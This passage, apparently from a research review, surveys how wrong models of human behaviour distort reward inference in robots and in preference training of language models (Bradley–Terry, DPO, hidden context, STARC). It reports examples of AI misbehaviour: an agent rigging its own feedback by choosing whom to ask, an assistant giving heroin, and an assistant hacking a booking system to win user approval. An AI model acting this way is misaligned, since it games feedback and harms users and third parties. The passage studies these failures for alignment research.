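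If Alice is reliable, the probability of eight days of waiting followed by a day of work is about 1 in 10,000 if she doesn't care and practically zero if she does. If she chooses at random, it is 1 in 512 whether she cares or not. Random choice is now by far the best explanation, and it fits both values of R equally well, so her behaviour provides almost no evidence about what she wants. The machine's probability that she doesn't care therefore falls back to 51%, close to the original 50%.

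Evans and colleagues' program can infer that a person prefers the option she chose less often. From data on someone who went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, it calculated a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, since a person with that preference may still give in when a doughnut is close. In a related experiment, 120 people rated explanations of similar routes, and the highest ratings went to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The program therefore interprets such behaviour much as people do, although people can misjudge each other.

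*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations with known rewards to measure how much a wrong model of human behaviour harms reward inference. A robot that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away, and the robot concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

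A bias can even make inference easier if the robot models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, whatever they valued. The robot's log-loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log-loss fell to 0.690. But Chan and colleagues note that a robot needs a precise model of the bias to benefit.

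### Options the person did not have

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over every option the person had, so the robot needs a list of those options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

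If someone chooses an option that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and switch to a safe default. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied choices that were on both the robot's list and the person's real list of options. They simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each kind of error. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's real list.

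| Robot's list compared with the person's | Where the best option appears | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, with nothing added | Both lists | 0.04 |
| Longer, with nothing missing | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Both lists | −0.001 |
| Longer, with nothing missing | Robot's list only | 0.228 |
| Some options missing, others added | Robot's list only | 2.059 |

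The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot did. The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they should. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero when both cases are equally likely. But a list that was too short tended to make the robot overconfident, and one that was too long tended to make it underconfident.

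The last row is much worse, with a maximum regret of 24.7. Here the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a woman who wants less sugar uses a vending machine that only has bars with 30 and 40 grams of sugar left. She takes the 30-gram bar. The robot thinks the machine offers bars with 10, 20 and 30 grams, so it concludes that she chose the most sugary one because she wants more sugar.

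If β is 1 and every 10 grams of sugar changes the reward by 1, this choice is 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants more sugar. A robot that started at even odds would now be 88% sure of the wrong preference. If it had known what was in stock, it would have been 73% sure of the right one. Adding the 40-gram bar to the robot's list would still leave it 73% sure that she wants more sugar.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards long lists, which make the worst case less likely. But their most realistic experiment shows that a long list can still do harm. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled "goal". The robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This extra option led to a very inaccurate belief and a regret of 0.666. The lists in the other experiments were random, and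 Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that real people's options do not arise this way.

### Plans longer than the record

People often do unpleasant things for a distant goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A machine that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A machine that infers her goal correctly will be right every day if its model of how she pursues that goal is also exact, but small errors in that model could bring its accuracy below 99%.

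Bayes' rule can then favour the wrong theory. Suppose the theory that she enjoys boredom assigns probability 0.99 to the dull task on each of the first 99 days and 0.01 to what she does on day 100. The whole record then has probability 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Suppose the other theory identifies her goal correctly but predicts her routine less precisely, assigning probability 0.94 to each day's action. The record then has probability 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The odds are 1.8 to 1 in favour of the wrong theory, and ten such records would raise them to more than 300 to 1. If she could reach the goal by a short cut, a machine using the wrong theory would predict that she prefers the dull work.

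Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that her behaviour would reveal her motive in practice, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. A theory that included the exam should therefore predict how she studies better. They find this reasonable, but point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

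The available data make the problem harder. Internet companies hold many short records of different people, but few that follow one person from the start of a plan to its end. Even a long record can have systematic gaps. A company may know that someone read course notes online every evening, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship as a result.

### Which movements count as choices

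The simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning takes a list of situations and actions as data. A video contains only images, so another program has to infer what people are doing. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. What this blow reveals about his values, if anything, depends on the mental process that preceded it. Labelling the blow as an ordinary action assumes that it does reveal something about his values, and the learning algorithm can't check this assumption because it never observes the mental process.

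A robot can also mistake an ordinary action for a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's improved block-building robot treats a side block as a signal for the one shape that requires it. A person who wants the other shape, which allows a block at the side or on top, and who isn't trying to signal anything will place a side block about half the time, and the robot will misread it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this kind of worry, but reply that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions gives those people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

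### Feedback that the agent can steer

So far, the person's behaviour has been evidence that the machine merely misreads. If the machine learns while it acts, it may also be able to influence the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after any complete history h of actions and observations. Let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions under those probabilities, and let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The process is riggable if the expected result of learning,

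Σ P(h | π) R̄(h),

depends on π. In that case, the agent's own behaviour can push the learning in a direction that suits it.

In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who maximises expected reward asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

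In a small simulated world, an agent in the role of a child can ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. If both parents would say "doctor", the agent expects more reward by not asking. Until it asks, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it can go straight to the banker's money, with a penalty of 0.1 for the step, and expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the standard the parents would have given, this earns −0.1, while going for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The agent has enough information to predict the parents' answer, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard.

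Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual repair in which the agent learns what the parents would have said if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. Nothing the agent does can change that fact, so it has no reason to avoid the question or choose whom to ask. But the designers must rigorously define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to stay open to correction.

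An assistance game rules out deliberate rigging, because the reward function is fixed from the start and a Bayesian agent can't expect its own actions to shift its average belief in a chosen direction. The blog post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that the same harm can still occur. If an agent assumes that people know what they want and pursue it with some noise, giving someone heroin can look like a good way to satisfy them, since they will ask for more. In the comments, Rohin Shah replies that the agent wouldn't be trying to corrupt the evidence. It might offer heroin as a test, see the person ask for more, and sincerely conclude that they love it.

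The two positions are compatible. If the observation model treats a request for heroin as a sign of liking it, a machine that can predict the request must already believe that the person would like the drug, so it has no need to rig anything. Either way the person gets heroin, and the fault lies in the observation model.

### Learning the observation model from data

Since any list of human biases is likely to be incomplete, researchers have tried to learn the observation model instead of writing it by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate the appeal of this approach with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the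 student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Behavioural data alone can't reveal a person's reward function, because any reward function can fit any behaviour under some way of planning. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the machine knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally. In the first case, a neural network is trained on the tasks with known rewards to learn how the person plans, and the machine uses it to infer the rewards in the others. In the second, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts to the person's behaviour while the machine infers the rewards.

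They tested these methods on 12 simulated people with different biases and amounts of noise, who moved around small grids. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum.

| What the machine assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Some reward functions are known | 89.5% |
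| The person plans nearly optimally | 85–86% |
| Neither of the two further assumptions | −4% to 3% |

The last row covers two versions of the method that learned both planning and rewards from scratch. For a person who planned perfectly, one of them predicted 72.4% of the actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, more than any other method. Yet its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. An exact planning algorithm, which didn't use a neural network, predicted 25.7% of the same person's actions but earned 98.1%. Many squares had several equally good moves, which makes actions hard to predict, but the comparison shows that predictive accuracy can reveal little about whether the inferred values are right.

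The exact algorithm was also fragile, and its score fell to 8.7% when the simulated person had Boltzmann noise. The learned planners worked for a much wider range of simulated people, but they scored only about 87% when the person planned perfectly. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that machines would need both data and knowledge about human psychology. They also call their assumption of consistent planning very strong, since people may have special habits for particular tasks.

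Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of human builders to train their Minecraft assistant, and compared eight candidate models. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half of the time with help from an experienced player. Two of the models learned to pursue the goal by trial and error, without human data. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning.

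| Model of the builder | Log-loss per action, building alone | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The goal-seeking model built far faster than people do and predicted their actions very poorly. Pure imitation predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated, and it finished less of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model to train their final assistant. In a test, human participants needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

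This success depends on the assumption that some reward functions are known. The models learned from five builders who all worked from a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so the researchers knew the goal behind every action. The participants in the final test were also building a house that the researchers had given them. Someone designing their own house may put up a wall to see how it looks and then tear it down, but the recordings contain no examples of people still deciding what to build.

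## Wrong observation models in the preference training of language models

Laidlaw and colleagues gave their builders a blueprint, but chatbot developers have none that shows what people want from an answer. Most rely on a single model of human choice, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. A developer trains a language model on a large amount of text and then on good example answers. Annotators then choose between two answers to the same prompt, which is often easier than writing an ideal answer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that accounts for these choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its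 earlier behaviour, because it may otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. The equation is the Boltzmann-rational model of a person choosing between two options, with β = 1. It is an observation model, so a language model trained with it can learn the wrong values for the same reasons as the robots in the earlier examples.

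Those robots had a posterior, but developers of language models usually pick the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, so the model has no range of reward functions to hedge across. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) objects to using a point estimate. If people like answers with a few emojis, the data do not show whether they would like many, and a reward model that kept a full distribution could represent that uncertainty. But Dragan adds that uncertainty does not help when the feedback is systematically biased.

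Some researchers train several preference models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train language models to search for pairs of answers on which the preference models disagree, so that people can label those pairs. They acknowledge that the preference models may also agree on an incorrect preference.

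### Preferences that no set of scores can reproduce

A reward model gives each answer one number, which limits the preferences it can represent. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that such cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. A might be clearer than B, B more detailed than C, and C shorter than A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

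Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of mismatch. If log-odds are differences between scores, those for A against B, B against C and C against A must add up to zero. In the cycle each is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so they add up to 1.22. Their measure, the triangle-curl, is the average square of this sum over random triples of answers. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They prove that if it is positive and no preference is close to unanimous, the log-loss of any reward model with bounded scores exceeds the best possible by at least a fixed amount, however large the network. In the cycle, the excess is about 0.02 nats per comparison.

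Preferences can violate the model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. People who prefer A to C only 73% of the time rank the answers consistently, but no scores fit their choices.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases converges to the Bradley–Terry model with the least KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, just as a posterior concentrates on the nearest wrong hypothesis. They tested this on two sets of artificial preferences that had the same best-fitting scores, though only one set followed the Bradley–Terry model.

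| Comparisons | Average error in predicted preferences, model true | Model false |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned scores approached the best-fitting ones about equally well in both cases, so the remaining gap comes from the model. Pukdee and colleagues also give developers a way to judge whether the model is plausible. It fits if and only if the same preferences could have come from drawing the winning and losing answers independently. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that the model fits data in which someone wrote each winning answer by editing the losing one.

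### Annotators who want different things

Preference training usually combines comparisons from many annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit for 60% of annotators and worse by 10 units for the other 40%, and everyone always picks the answer that is better for them. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But the average effect of choosing A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

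More data increases confidence in the wrong answer. After 100 comparisons the standard error is about 0.2, and a careful developer might still doubt that A is better. After 10,000 it is about 0.02, and the estimate is twenty standard errors from zero on the wrong side. A full posterior would be just as narrow, and every member of an ensemble would produce nearly the same estimate.

The comparisons do not reveal the mistake. If the 40% lost only 0.1 each, they would make the same choices, but A would be better on average by 0.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

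Less reliable annotators would help, because this kind of data shows the strength of a preference only through how rarely people choose against it. If each person chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, given their own stakes, those who gain 1 would pick A 73% of the time and those who lose 10 would almost never pick it. A would win only 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted difference would be −0.25, which has the right sign but is far too small.

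Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it. The Borda count can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

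The result is not always bad. If the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving extreme preferences less weight can be an advantage, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

They found the problem in real data from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time. A reward model trained on both sets, without labels to tell them apart,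 did so 25% of the time.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores, which widened where the two goals conflicted. When they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

### What the evaluator does not see

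Annotators who agree can all be wrong, because they judge only what they see. Dragan imagines a user who asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up.

If annotators compared this result with an honest message that the restaurant was full, they would probably choose the reservation nearly every time. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for what the annotator saw, so training treats approval of the visible result as approval of everything the model did. Hiring more annotators does not average out the error if they all see the same screen. Dragan also mentions a study of tasks with known reward functions, in which training on human feedback improved evaluators' ratings while actual performance got worse.

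Dragan expects capable models to have some understanding of what people want. Such a model could probably predict that the user would object to the hack, but that knowledge is not part of the training objective. Dragan considers it promising for developers to ask the model directly, but in an example from the talk, a model gave opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether it had to explain itself.

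### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. It relies on a formula for the model that best trades off reward against the penalty for changing:

R(y) = τ ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] + constant

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and τ is the weight of the penalty. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so substituting the formula into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the language model's probabilities. The observation model is unchanged, but the reward function is now implicit in those probabilities.

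Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. DPO's formula assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. In their example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 3 and 1, and each starts with probability one third. The model's single parameter can either raise the probability of A relative to C and lower that of B, or do the reverse. The data are unlimited, but almost all the comparisons are between A and C.

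People choose A over C 73% of the time. With τ = 10, DPO reproduces this figure by raising the probability of A to 36.7%, which cuts the probability of B, the best answer, to 30.1%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Training with an accurate reward model would instead raise the probability of B and bring the average reward to about 2.02. DPO would also have raised it if most of the comparisons had been between A and B, so the outcome depends on which pairs the annotators saw.

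Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each answer in the data to absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general set of comparisons and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model answered 25% of the questions correctly before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO still assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true. A larger network can reduce the error Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not the one Wills and colleagues measure with the triangle-curl.

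### Making accurate probabilities worse

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, first taught a language model the right answer, then trained it on comparisons. They used predictions about physical events instead of values, which let them check the results against the truth. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it should not touch. The model reads a description of the scene and assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes. The researchers simulated 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error for each situation, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. On new layouts, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

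In the next stage, a simulated judge compared two possible outcomes and truthfully reported which was closer to what had happened. Bradley–Terry training on 64 comparisons per situation raised the probability the model gave to outcomes that never occurred in that situation from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another.

An outcome that never happens can still win many comparisons by being closer than its rival to what did happen. Suppose, as a simpler case, that a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "middle" wins whenever the cube is on the right, because it is closer to the cube's actual position. "Middle" also wins half its comparisons with "right", and "left" and "right" each win half of theirs against each other. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three outcomes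 a probability of one third, including "middle".

Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated that the best fit would put 38 points on outcomes that never occurred, and runs with 1,024 comparisons per situation stayed close to that figure. Another model, trained on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. The comparisons therefore contained the necessary information, and the error came from the wrong observation model. But this remedy requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, and nobody knows that about human annotators.

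The damage depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. With the safety threshold chosen before the comparisons, the robot wrongly rejected a push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss but required knowing the true frequencies. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible accidents. When Shi and colleagues removed them, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average loss per decision was less than one point of utility. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of judge, and it omits DPO's comparison with an earlier version of the model.

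### Richer feedback, or no single reward

Other proposals collect more informative feedback or drop the assumption that one reward function explains everyone's choices. Their results depend heavily on what they assume instead, as the 60/40 example shows.

| Approach | Main assumption | Choice in the 60/40 example |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Everyone shares one reward function | A |
| Spread of scores | Scores follow bell curves | A, unless it penalises a wide spread |
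| Nash learning | Only how often people prefer an answer matters | A |
| Willingness to pay | Money is worth the same to everyone | B |
| Personalised rewards | The system can tell which group a user is in | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay for the answer they prefer, because people find it hard to score an answer on a numerical scale. If these prices were proportional to the gains and losses in the example, their average would have the right sign. But a student who needs the Pell Grant may not be able to pay much for information about it.

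Personalised reward models use information about the user as an input. In the example, they would give an average gain of 0.6 over giving everyone B, if different people can receive different answers. Learning the groups from the choices alone is harder. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. Liu and colleagues ask what developers should estimate in the first place when people differ, since an average, a separate reward for each group and a compromise acceptable to all can lead to different answers.

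Instead of using a reward function, Nash learning looks for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time to any alternative. This allows for cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. With only two answers, however, the solution is to give the one the majority prefers.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares such methods by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, a ratio of about β/2, where β is the annotators' rationality parameter. Standard training with a reward model does worse, and its ratio has no upper limit if the comparison pairs are not drawn independently from one distribution. Even the best guarantee weakens as β grows. In the 60/40 example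 the annotators never make a mistake, so β is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the ratio.

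## How large the error in the inferred values becomes

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or to disastrous ones. The error in an inferred reward function is its distance from the true one. Regret is the true reward that an agent loses by acting on the inferred function, and it can be very large even when the error is small.

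Suppose a garden robot is learning how much its owner values water on the lawn. The true value of x litres per square metre is x − x²/20, which rises to 5 at x = 10 and then falls as the grass drowns. The robot's hypothesis class contains only straight lines of the form wx, and the owner has rated only amounts between 0 and 2 litres. If those amounts are evenly spread, the least-squares fit has w = 0.925, and the inferred value differs from the true value by at most 0.05 in that range.

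A robot that can use at most 2 litres uses 2, which is also the best available choice under the true values, so its regret is zero. A robot that can use up to 30 litres uses 30. It expects a value of 27.75 but gets −15, when it could have got 5. In general, the regret is zero if the robot's limit M is 10 litres or less, and (M − 10)²/20 otherwise.

The robot's uncertainty does not reveal the error in its inferred values. After 1,000 ratings, each with noise of 0.1, its 95% interval for the value of 30 litres runs from about 27.6 to 27.9.

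### When two reward functions count as the same

Comparing reward functions number by number is misleading. Doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing any decision. If all the rewards are tiny, a reward function is numerically close to its negative, which reverses every preference.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares two reward functions by whether the same policies are best under both or, more strictly, whether both rank all policies in the same order. The stricter test matters for an agent that can't find the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

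They prove that two functions rank all policies alike exactly when three operations can turn one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The third, potential shaping, moves reward earlier or later:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a person scales down a reward for each step of delay.

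Now let f be the observation model that the learner assumes and g the one that really links the person's values to their behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner sees the person's policy exactly and settles on a reward function R_H that would produce it:

f(R_H) = g(R\*)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R_H is always equivalent to the true reward function R\*, f recovers the right answer when f is the correct model, and f can explain any behaviour g produces. They work out exactly which errors the three standard models are robust to. The third, the maximum-entropy model, assumes that people seek reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their present and future choices random.

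| Assumed model | Learner finds the best policies if | Learner finds the full ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The person is exactly as assumed | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | The person acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same best policies | The person fits the model, with any α |

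The Boltzmann-rational model is fairly tolerant of misspecification if only the best policies matter. Someone who takes the best of five options 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time isn't Boltzmann-rational, but the learner still identifies their best option because they choose it most often. Biases and habits can break this condition. For example, someone who always walks around the spot where a table used to stand takes the worse route most often.

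### Measuring partial errors

Two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so equivalence can't distinguish a slight error from a serious one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance called STARC. They take the smallest function that differs from a given reward function only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, and scale it to length one. The STARC distance between two reward functions is half the ordinary distance between the resulting functions. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if exactly one of them gives every policy the same value.

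The STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. When an agent changes policy because the new one scores higher under the inferred reward function, its true loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such change, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance.

For a single choice with no later consequences, the distance equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions across the available options. For the garden robot, the distance is 0.014 if the options run from 0 to 2 litres and 0.95 if they run from 0 to 30. The two functions are the same in both cases, but over the wider range they rank the options in nearly opposite orders.

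If the assumed model would reveal the full ranking when correct, as the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models would, then the error under this distance stays within ε exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward function within ε of the true one. This is because the learner infers that function or an equivalent one. The optimal model would not reveal the full ranking, and in all but the simplest problems it can't guarantee an arbitrarily small error, even when it is correct.

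*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same distinction between the reward function that a wrong model implies, which is well defined, and the one the person really has. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the two are close, the inferred reward function transfers to new environments as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual sampling error. But behaviour alone can't show how close the two reward functions are.

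### Small mistakes without a small-error guarantee

Suppose one person values tea 0.01 more than coffee and another values coffee 0.01 more than tea. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their values are opposite, so the STARC distance between them is 1, but a disturbance of half a percentage point can make one person's behaviour look like the other's. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous observation model can guarantee an error below 1 under disturbances of behaviour, however small. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models are both continuous.

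The result is less serious than it sounds, because the people in the example hardly care what they drink. STARC measures loss as a share of what is at stake, which here is only 0.01. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that their proof establishes the problem only for reward functions very close to indifference, which may be unlikely. Requiring large rewards does not remove the problem, because large rewards can cancel over time, as they do under potential shaping, and leave almost nothing that affects a choice.

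Their result about discount rates also relies on cancelling rewards, but it doesn't need anyone to be indifferent. Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or go to a party first. Her discount rate is 0.9. Consider two possibilities:

- The party is worth 2 and has no after-effects.
- The party is worth 38, and the hangover in the next step is worth −40.

At her discount rate of 0.9, the second party is worth 38 − 0.9 × 40 = 2, so she behaves identically in both cases. With β = 1, she goes to the party 73% of the time. But at a discount rate of 0.95, the second party is worth 38 − 0.95 × 40 = 0. At that rate, the party is better by 1 under one reward function and going home is better by 1 under the other, so the distance between the two functions is 1.

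A learner that assumes a rate of 0.95 sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it must infer the same function in both. Its answer is therefore at least 0.5 away from one of the two functions. Making the rates closer doesn't help, because larger rewards make up for the smaller gap. For example, if the learner assumed 0.91, a party worth 182 and a hangover worth −200 would have the same effect.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results. In 2024 they proved that it can't guarantee an error below 0.5 for any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. This result covers all three standard models.

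The same holds for a wrong transition model, which gives the probabilities of what happens after each action. For example, on a slippery grid, a step to the right might lead straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Steps to the left earn the corresponding negative amounts. Both functions average 1 for a step to the right, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. Once the ground is dry and steps go straight, they lead to movement in opposite directions.

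These errors do not always lead to bad actions. A Boltzmann learner that infers the woman's rewards with a rate of 0.95 and then plans with the same rate will still recommend the party, because it chose the reward function to reproduce her behaviour. But the errors can matter when circumstances change. If a hangover cure comes on the market, a robot that has inferred that the party has no after-effects will have no reason to buy it. Even a correct observation model would not rule out such failures because, as Skalse and Abate note, behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee good results under every other transition model or discount rate.

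### When better models give better inferences

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner represents the reward function with parameters θ and picks the θ that makes the data most probable. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the observation model as the KL divergence of the person's real behaviour from the model's predictions.

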